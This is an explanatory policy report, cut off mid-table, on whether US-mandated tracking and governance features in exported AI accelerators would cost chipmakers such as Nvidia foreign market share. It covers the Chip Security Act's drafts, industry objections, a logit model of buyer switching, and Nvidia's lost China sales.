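# Market-share risk to chipmakers that ship governance features

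## What are governance features, and who would have to ship them?

Governance features are functions in AI chips, or in the software that runs them, that help enforce rules about where a chip is, who holds it or what it does. Some let a government or the chipmaker check on a chip, while others let them restrict it or switch it off. The US Congress is close to requiring some of the milder features on exported chips, mainly to catch smuggling into China. Chipmakers and their trade associations object that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers.

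### The chips, the sellers and the licences

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once. Developers of large models link thousands of accelerators in data centres. Nvidia sells the most, under generation names such as Hopper (which includes the H200) and its successor, Blackwell. AMD sells a rival line, Instinct. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, mainly for their own data centres, where customers rent time on them. Huawei's Ascend is the best-known Chinese product. In March, FDD Action (2026), a group campaigning for chip tracking, quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

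Buyers abroad include large US cloud companies, which fill their own overseas data centres, and neoclouds, whose main business is buying accelerators in bulk and renting them out. Telecom operators, AI developers and governments with national computing projects also buy chips. A US cloud company keeps control of its chips wherever they are, whereas chips sold to a foreign neocloud or ministry come under the buyer's control.

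The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts controlled goods by classification number. A chip falls under 3A090 if its computing performance, or its performance relative to its size, passes a set threshold, and 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The classification and destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence and how strictly BIS reviews the application. Exporters of advanced AI chips must obtain a licence and cannot presume that BIS will grant it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The same applies to re-exporting a chip from one foreign country to another or transferring it within a country. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment.

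China faces some of the tightest limits. US rules bar Blackwell sales there, while BIS considers sales of the older H200 case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). But BIS licenses only the sale and has few ways of seeing where a chip goes afterwards. FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

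### Six kinds of feature

Governance features differ in how much they reveal about a chip's owner and how much power they give someone else. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Feature | How it works | What it reveals | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and inventory | Auditors visit the data centre and match serial numbers against sales records | Which chips are on site that day | Enter the building; no power over the chip |
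| Attestation | The chip signs a statement with a secret key that it holds | The chip's identity, its firmware and any location data in the statement | Notice a missing or false report and start an inquiry |
| Timed location check | Servers at known places measure how long the chip takes to answer | The greatest possible distance between chip and server | Notice that a chip has left its approved region |
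| Workload report | Software records how hard the chips work, and on what sort of job | The scale and type of the owner's computing | Watch part of the owner's business |
| Usage limit | Firmware caps speed, the number of linked chips or the area where they run | Possibly nothing | Rule out certain uses in advance |
| Remote disabling | The chip stops or slows on command, or when a renewal code fails to arrive | Possibly nothing | Halt the owner's work |

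Attestation uses ordinary cryptography. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip, which the chip uses to sign statements. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that chip and has not been altered. A signed statement can still be false, however. If the chip determines its location from a network address, someone who disguises the address can get a false location signed.

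Timed checks deal with that weakness by relying on the speed of light. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which excludes mainland China. A cheat can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key or placing the real chip nearby. The check gives only a radius around the server, not an exact location, and slow networks widen that radius.

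Whether such a scheme would work on hundreds of thousands of chips is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview from MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its tracking software, so it is hard to maintain that tracking is outright infeasible, at least for Nvidia.

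Inspections, attestation, timed checks and workload reports all leave the chip running as before, but workload reports also reveal what the customer is doing, which may be a trade or state secret. Usage limits and remote disabling take some control away from the owner, and a buyer who would accept an annual audit may well refuse a chip that a foreign government can turn off. The risk to market share therefore depends a good deal on which features a mandate contains.

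### The Chip Security Act

The main live proposal began near the middle of that range and left room to move towards the far end. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Within a year the department would also have studied further mechanisms, including methods of preventing tampering, verifying workloads and changing how illicitly acquired chips function, along with any others it chose to add. Those it judged appropriate would have become compulsory within two years of the study.

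Later drafts gave the industry more time and more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up substitute text from July 2025, extends the deadline from 180 days to one year. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted at the end of August kept the longer deadline. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports the measure. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

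The committee's version no longer requires location verification in the chip itself. The Commerce Department can choose from a list of options, and on-site audits alone could meet the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares this version with the original and finds it weaker in several places. Audits need only be "periodic", so a data centre with advance notice could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. The study of stronger mechanisms moves from one year after enactment to two, and the department "may" impose what it finds, where the original said "shall". Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. Rehman reports having no legal training, but the comparison rests on quoted text. Rehman also suggests that industry lobbying caused the delays, but acknowledges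 that this is an assumption.

A fuller text followed on 28 June 2026, when Huizenga filed the measure as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists the menu as follows:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic declarations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity that the department judges reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
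- timed location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the declarations in the second item "attestations". These are statements by a company, not the signed statements by a chip that engineers call attestation. A US company that makes such a declaration must show continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This suits an American cloud company running its own data centre in, say, Malaysia. A foreign neocloud that owns its chips could use this route only if the department judged either it or someone vouching for it to be reliable. The bill also lets the department vary the mechanism by region and by party, so two buyers of the same Nvidia chip could face quite different requirements.

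The covered chips are those under 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related numbers, and functionally equivalent products, provided that their makers design or market them for data centres. Central processors, network switches and chips that stay in the United States are not covered. The requirement applies to exports and to the companies that design the chips, so a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC is exempt unless it also did the design. In practice the requirement is US-wide, and would apply to Nvidia and AMD, and to Google or Amazon when they ship qualifying accelerators to data centres abroad.

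The June text also limits how intrusive the features must be. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) These clauses limit what the Act requires but do not ban such features, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The study of enhanced mechanisms, due after two years and then annually for three more, no longer explicitly includes workload verification or changes to the functioning of stolen chips. It still covers ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" that the department thinks appropriate against unauthorised use, so a wary foreign buyer could conclude that more intrusive features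 might still follow.

Huizenga's text addresses the market-share worry by allowing waivers. Each year the department must assess how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. It may waive a requirement only if it finds that the requirement unduly burdens US competitiveness, that it is inconsistent with national security, and that the department's other export-control powers have not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips free of the same requirements. Congress must receive a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days before any waiver. Chips that carry the mechanisms might also face looser export controls, since the department's reports must include any recommendations for loosening them. The 2025 bill already contained this idea and anticipated larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

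The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million over 2026–2031, to pay the equivalent of ten extra full-time BIS staff, and expected BIS to deny more licences as a result. It did not estimate lost sales. Budget rules do not count a new condition on an export licence as a mandate on business, so its review of private costs covered only the requirement that companies without licences supply information on request.

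### Where the Act stands

The Act's route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Banks's office circulated a news report that the Senate's package of agreed amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two companion bills (*Tech*, 2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

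Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, which seems to have removed the last obstacle in the negotiations. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills and that Scott's was the final approval they needed. Bloomberg, which Faisal cites for the timing, expected the compromise text as soon as that week. No final text was public as of 5 December 2026, so the Act's inclusion is likely but unconfirmed. It is also uncertain whether the menu, the waiver and the kill-switch clause survive in their June form.

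The chipmakers' objection combines three questions. The first is whether buyers would switch, which depends on how much they mind a particular feature and whether anyone else can sell them enough comparable chips. The second is how much revenue the company would lose. A few small customers might leave with little effect, while the loss of one large government programme could cost billions of dollars. The third is whether a wider mandate would prevent the loss, which depends on where the buyers would go. A rule that binds both Nvidia and AMD removes the reason to leave one for the other, and extending it to allied countries would close off suppliers there, but neither step would add the features to Huawei's chips.

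## How could a governance feature cost a chipmaker sales?

Chipmakers first point to their reliance on foreign sales. About three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 came from outside the United States, according to a trade-association figure that Flynn (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*. The figure covers all chips, not just accelerators. Flynn is a senior vice president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose 80 members include chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs. He argues that sales abroad pay for research at home, so a rule that drives foreign buyers away would eventually weaken the American lead in AI.

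### The industry case and the replies

ITI's main concern is trust. ITI (2025) warned congressional leaders in a September letter that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free", and that America's allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might consider more private. Flynn expanded on this in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, written a week before the House committee took up the bill in March 2026. Flynn wrote that companies can have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology. Some countries already want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned certain American programs from government use. Flynn considers their fears unfounded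 but still expects them to cost sales.

Nvidia and AMD also belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the Act in March (SIA 2026). Its president, John Neuffer, objected to "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms and warned that rushing complex, costly and unproven features into law could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

Supporters reply that the features would do much less than buyers are said to fear. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point rebuttal from an AI safety advocacy group, focuses on timed location checks. These would run as software under the owner's control, locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and be unable to read data or slow the chip. The group adds that Nvidia's customers already accept closer monitoring, since power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026)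 stresses that the Chinese alternative is weak, quoting Chris McGuire's forecast that the fivefold performance gap with Huawei will widen to seventeenfold by 2027.

Both sides could be right, because the CAIS Action Fund describes what the software would do and ITI predicts what buyers would believe about it. But ITI offers little evidence for its prediction. In its letter, ITI claims "strong indications" of lost competitiveness but names no customer that had threatened to leave. Flynn's examples concern software and cloud services, which the Act does not cover. They show that some allies distrust American technology even without a tracking mandate, but not how much a mandate would add to that distrust.

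Huizenga's June 2026 text would give the government more access to location data than supporters' assurances suggest. It lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current end user of every exported covered chip, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or guarding the chip. The department may also require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. According to the CAIS Action Fund, however, location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A rival chipmaker could accurately cite the text's clauses when selling to a worried government ministry.

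TechNet, another trade association, makes a related argument about data sovereignty, a country's control over the data and computing within its borders. Foreign governments could see remote checks as giving the United States continuing technical visibility into their infrastructure, even if nobody looked at any user data. They might respond by requiring locally controlled hardware or restricting American products. TechNet also points out that many secure data centres are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so their chips could not answer a remote server.

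The June text partly addresses this by requiring rules that explain how the requirements apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and that allow flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. Air-gapped sites can use audits, which solves the technical problem. But audits could make the political problem worse, because some governments may find an auditor in a ministry's data centre more intrusive than a timing signal.

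The trade associations also doubt that the technology is ready. SIA and TechNet were among the groups that asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it. The bill's lead sponsors instead asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March 2026 to begin implementing some of its provisions, according to *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), published by Senator Tom Cotton's office.

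Representative Foster says Nvidia privately called chip tracking feasible, which weakens this objection. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The magazine noted that this goes further than anything Nvidia has said in public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster did not ask them why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America.

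Foster's account is one side's recollection of unrecorded conversations, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed it had built a tool that uses signal delays to show which country a chip is in, as Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (2025) reported. It is less clear whether the checks would withstand determined smugglers, or whether smaller vendors could add them as easily. Foster's account also doesn't rebut the trust argument, since a feature can be easy to build and still put buyers off.

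Supporters argue that verification would increase sales. The CAIS Action Fund says that without it, the US government has to either block exports to places with a smuggling risk or tolerate the smuggling. Blocking exports would lose customers and give them a reason to invest in Chinese technology. Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments made a similar case to congressional leaders in June. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, quotes their prediction of "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets. These companies have a financial interest in a mandate, since they could sell their services to chipmakers under it. Their prediction also depends on the US government loosening export controls, which the June text does not require.

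ITI and TechNet would rather strengthen enforcement. Flynn's testimony supports increasing BIS's budget by $215 million, or about 90 percent. The extra money could help BIS catch some smugglers without adding anything to the chips, which would avoid the loss of trust that ITI fears. FDD Action responds that BIS cannot keep up with diversion at its current scale without technology that helps it detect the missing chips.

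### Cost, delay and lost performance

A governance feature can put off even a buyer who has no political objection to it if it makes the chip more expensive, slower or later to arrive. The direct costs of location checks look small. Transformer cites research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS also estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. At those prices, the largest server network would cost as much each year as 250 to 350 chips.

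Those figures don't include the cost of human work. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that legitimate companies would spend time and money on unclear rules and false alarms while experienced smugglers found ways around them. Hoefer gives no estimate of the cost. Audits need people at every site, so the cost per chip would be highest for a neocloud with a few chips at each of many sites, and could be far lower for a large operator with one huge campus.

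Delay could matter more than money to a buyer in a hurry to open a data centre. According to Transformer, IAPS thinks a location system could be ready in as little as six months, whereas major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. The June text reduces the risk of delay because it does not call for physical changes to hardware. Licensing also causes delay, and Flynn told senators that even a perceived threat of slow licensing can make foreign customers reconsider American technology. A mandate would lengthen the wait if BIS had to investigate every failed check before approving the next shipment, but would shorten it, as the tracking companies predict, if BIS trusted verified buyers enough to approve them quickly.

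TechNet warns that security mechanisms without rigorous testing could degrade performance. The CAIS Action Fund counters that a location check would run separately from the customer's computing, much as temperature monitoring does. Neither offers a measurement, but a timed check needs only a short message and a signature, so even one every minute should use a negligible part of an accelerator's capacity. According to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to protect its own TPUs from theft. Alphabet's use suggests that the burden is tolerable in large data centres, but it is little evidence of whether customers would trust such a check, because Alphabet is tracking chips that it owns.

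Usage limits are different because they are meant to reduce what the chip can do. The June text requires the later study of enhanced mechanisms to analyse their effect on performance. A vendor can largely avoid losing sales this way by keeping the feature outside the path of the customer's computation and publishing benchmarks with it on and off.

### Fear of surveillance

Any feature that reports information can raise fears of surveillance, but how much the reports reveal varies greatly. An exporter already has to tell BIS where a licensed chip is going and who will use it. A location check confirms that the chip is still there, which is new information but seldom secret. Workload reports are much more sensitive. Flynn's article singled out the mention of "workload verification methods" in the version of the bill then before the committee, because customers would fear that Washington could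 learn what they were computing. The June text no longer mentions these methods.

Customers do not treat all data collection alike. Nvidia's own tracking tool monitors chip health and collects network addresses and other telemetry, according to Parameter, but customers choose whether to install it and get a useful service in return. ITI accepts commercial location checks but objects to the government requiring them. A chipmaker could therefore lose few sales over software that customers ask for, and more over the same software if Washington requires it.

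Several design choices would reduce the fear:

- The customer could run the software and see every message that leaves the building. Publishing the source code would let the buyer's engineers inspect it, provided that they could also confirm that the program on the chip matched the published version.
- The system could collect only coarse locations. A radius of 50 miles, or 80 kilometres, corresponds to a round trip of about half a millisecond at the speed of light, so it requires a server very close by. Often the country is enough. A data centre in Indonesia could make do with a far larger radius than one in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border.
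- Someone other than Nvidia or the US government could run the landmark servers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google cloud servers, Transformer reports, so the job does not need special machines. The June text calls for a "trusted" server without saying who must operate it.

A dishonest operator of an independent server could report a shorter delay than it measured, making a diverted chip look closer than it is. Using several operators that are unlikely to collude would reduce this risk, at some extra cost. The servers could then report only whether each chip was inside its approved region, without sharing the raw timings.

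### Fear of being cut off

A buyer who has spent billions of dollars on accelerators may worry more about Washington stopping the chips from working than about Washington monitoring them. Remote disabling is the obvious cause of this fear, but a usage limit that someone else can tighten later also raises it, as does a licence that the chip must renew to keep working. The renewal design is especially risky for the owner because the chip stops by default if a diplomatic quarrel, a bankruptcy or a broken network delays a renewal.

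Flynn told senators that the European Union was considering a proposal, driven by fears of an American "kill switch", to assess whether it relied too heavily on foreign cloud services. This is some evidence that dependence on American suppliers already worries European governments. But a cloud provider can close an account without any special feature in the chip, so the case does not show how those governments would react to a feature that checks a chip's location but cannot stop the chip from working.

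The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause does not ban them. Buyers also have reason to watch what the sponsors want next. In 2025 Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill that would stop chips from booting up without a proper export licence. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, Foster said that stricter legislation would follow in the new year, requiring a licence to operate advanced accelerators and a check of that licence before a chip could connect. A foreign ministry could accept the supporters' description of today's location check and still refuse to buy if it expected the check to become the basis for locking the chips.

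The best remedy is to leave out the disabling function and let outsiders confirm that it is missing. Nvidia says its tracking tool cannot shut chips down remotely, Parameter reports. That promise covers only the current version, since whoever can push new firmware to a chip can in principle change what it does. Buyers would be better protected if updates required their approval and the chip kept working as before when they refused one. Owner-controlled updates also make a governance feature easier to remove, so they would need to be paired with inspections or alarms triggered by missing reports.

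### New security flaws

Any feature that responds to outside messages gives attackers something to probe. Hoefer warns that location beacons, GPS parts or functions that "call home" could expose chips to manipulation and let attackers use a tracking system to locate sensitive sites. The blogger Muffett, in *Chips Security Act gains industry support*, sees a risk of supply-chain attacks and of intrusions like Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone networks. A bank or an intelligence agency could decide against a product because of one serious flaw.

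These warnings apply to some of the bill's proposals more than others. A timed check needs neither GPS nor a radio beacon, and an on-site audit adds no code. Hoefer also says that someone could cheat by routing location signals through other networks, but this cannot make a chip look nearer in a timed check. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that modern accelerators already contain the attestation functions that a check would use, and that cloud companies rely on them to prove that nobody has altered a customer's system. Reusing these functions adds less new code than building a tracking system from nothing, but a flaw in the software that handles the check's messages could still let an intruder in.

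No published case shows an attacker breaking into an accelerator through location-verification software, but this is weak evidence of safety because few such systems have been in use for long. Vendors can reduce the risk by keeping the software small, denying it access to the customer's data and paying outside researchers to attack it. The June text says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It also tells the department to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks if it later considers stronger mechanisms.

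### Bans by the buyer's own government

A government may ban governed chips. Unlike distrust among individual buyers, a ban can end a whole country's purchases at once, including those of companies that would have preferred to keep buying. TechNet warns about localisation mandates, and Flynn mentions existing government bans on American software. According to Transformer, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the tracking bill appeared.

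Almost any feature could provoke a ban, since a government can act on suspicion or use the feature as a pretext for protecting its own industry. Technical choices such as coarse data and local servers may satisfy a regulator with a real concern about privacy, but not one that wants to promote a domestic chip. Agreements between governments might help more. For example, if the host country's own inspectors did the audits and shared only the results, the arrangement would look less like foreign surveillance. The June text leaves some room for this, since the mechanisms may vary by region.

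### A simple model of buyers' choices

Economists often describe choices among competing products with a logit model. Each product gets an attractiveness score that combines price, speed, software, trust and anything else buyers care about, and its market share is proportional to the exponential of that score. If vendors A, B and C have scores *a*, *b* and *c*, A's share is exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*) + exp(*c*)). The exponential keeps every share positive and makes shares depend only on differences between scores, so shares stay the same if every score falls by the same amount.

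In a hypothetical market, vendor A has 80 percent of sales, another US vendor, B, has 15 percent, and a Chinese vendor, C, has 5 percent. Only A adds a governance feature, which lowers A's score by 0.3. Since exp(−0.3) is about 0.74, A's weight falls from 80 to 59.3 while the other weights stay the same. Dividing each weight by the new total of 79.3 gives the new shares.

| Vendor | Share before | Weight after | Share after |
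|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the feature | 80% | 59.3 | 74.8% |
| B, another US vendor | 15% | 15 | 18.9% |
| C, a Chinese vendor | 5% | 5 | 6.3% |

A loses about 5.2 percentage points, or 6.5 percent of its sales. Three-quarters of that goes to B, because the model divides lost customers among the rivals in proportion to their existing shares. In this example, a rule that binds one company mostly helps its American competitor. If A's share falls from 80 to 74.8 percent, the new markets that supporters describe would have to expand the total market open to A by about 7 percent for its sales to recover.

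The same average fall of 0.3 could come from a few buyers who react strongly. Suppose the feature lowers A's score by 3 for one buyer in ten and doesn't matter to the rest. A's share among the wary buyers falls from 80 to about 17 percent, and its overall share falls to 73.7 percent, slightly lower than if every buyer's score had fallen by 0.3. This case may be more realistic if a few governments fear being cut off and most commercial customers mainly want fast chips. The loss would also be easier to reduce, because A could offer those few buyers audits or locally run servers without changing anything for the others.

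The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. Nobody has measured the 0.3, and the model leaves out several things that would change the answer. For example, it assumes B and C can supply everyone who wants to switch. If C could not produce more than its original 5 percent, the model would give A 75.8 percent and B 19.2 percent. If both rivals were sold out, dissatisfied buyers would have to wait, buy from A anyway or do without.

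The model also leaves out switching costs. A company that has written its software for A's chips would have to pay for new engineering work to switch, and might lose performance. Any loss of sales could therefore come slowly, perhaps as customers planned their next data centres. The model also holds buyers' opinion of B fixed when A adds the feature. A buyer who distrusts the US government would probably think less of every American vendor, whether or not its chips had the feature, so more of A's lost sales would go to C than the table suggests.

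## How much of Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market came from distrust of its chips?

Distrust of its chips probably explains only a small part of Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, although nobody can separate it cleanly from the other causes. US export controls had already stopped most of the business by the time the Chinese government steered companies away from the chips, after suggesting that they could be tracked or shut down. Beijing also had several other reasons to discourage purchases. This is the only large case of its kind, and Nvidia cites it as evidence that even a proposed mandate can reduce sales.

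### The H20 and the summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US export controls in 2023 barred it from selling its stronger chips there. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which in effect banned it. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026.

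The administration reversed itself in mid-July, and Huang announced the news in Beijing. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. The German broadcaster DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC because Chinese customers wanted more than Nvidia had in stock.

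On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to reach or control a device. The regulator gave two reasons, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator didn't name the experts or present any test of an H20. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that it told Nvidia to submit proof materials. The Chip Security Act had not advanced in Congress since it was introduced in May.

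The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. It published a longer denial in English and Chinese the next week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack and would damage trust in American technology. It accepts monitoring software that customers know about and control, but compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

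Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a buyer cannot easily confirm that a complex chip lacks a hidden function. Nvidia also argued mainly against remote disabling, whereas the bill's first requirement was location verification. The location tool that Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 gives some support to the regulator's claim about the company's capabilities, but no public evidence shows that the H20s on sale in July 2025 contained a tracking function.

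### Pressure on Chinese buyers

By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state or private companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices went out over several weeks, so some may have preceded the summons. Fortune (2025) also reported that officials were pushing companies, especially those with government ties, to halt purchases.

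The US government began granting H20 licences that same month, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them. *Form 10-Q* (2026), Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2026, says that the Chinese government restricted the sales.

One Chinese regulator had warned that Nvidia's chips might be dangerous, but in September a second objected that China was getting inferior ones. The antitrust authority preliminarily found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them products degraded to comply with US export controls. It said this broke the conditions under which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

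### The H200 in 2026

The next test involved a stronger chip, the H200. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the United States. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The first licences followed in February and covered small quantities for named customers. Each chip had to go through the United States for inspection, which made it subject to a 25 percent import tariff. Nvidia could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

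Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences when it published its annual report soon afterwards, and it did not know whether China would admit the chips. Some later reached China, but in the quarter to 26 July 2026, Hopper data-centre products shipped there brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia said Chinese restrictions had again limited it to a fraction of the shipments that Washington allowed, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments. It is unclear how many purchases Beijing formally approved, or for whom.

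Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper data-centre products to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia had commercial as well as political reasons to stop. It was short of supply, and the H200 was two generations behind its newest chip, Rubin. The tariff alone probably did not make the sales unprofitable, since Nvidia's gross margin across all products was about 75 percent.

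In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), Huang argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he did not ask for the Chinese market back, and said that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply.

### China revenue and share

Sales began to fall before the summons. H20 sales dropped by $4 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025, as Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat* reported, so they must have been at least $4 billion in the previous quarter. Nvidia's November 2026 outlook assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

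| Period | Nvidia's sales in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 26 January 2025 | $17.1 billion from all products, or 13% of total revenue | Nvidia's annual report for that year |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | At least $4 billion from the H20 | Inferred from the later fall |
| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | H20 sales $4 billion lower than in the previous quarter | Daily Sabah |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | About $60 million from the H20 under the new licences | Nvidia |
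| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion from Hopper data-centre products | Calculated from Nvidia |
| Quarter to January 2027 | No data-centre computing revenue assumed | secwatch.observer |

The rows measure different things. The annual figure includes gaming and other products, and Nvidia assigned that revenue by the customer's billing address. Nvidia could still ship gaming and workstation chips to China in mid-2026, so its total Chinese revenue had not fallen to zero.

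In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50 percent, from about 95 percent four years earlier. In October 2025 he put it at zero. He did not explain how he had calculated these figures. If they are roughly right, Nvidia had already lost nearly half of the market by May 2025, when the Chip Security Act was introduced, so suspicion aroused by the bill cannot explain that part of the loss.

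### Which explanation fits?

Each possible cause would leave a somewhat different pattern in the timing of the losses and in the chips and buyers affected.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
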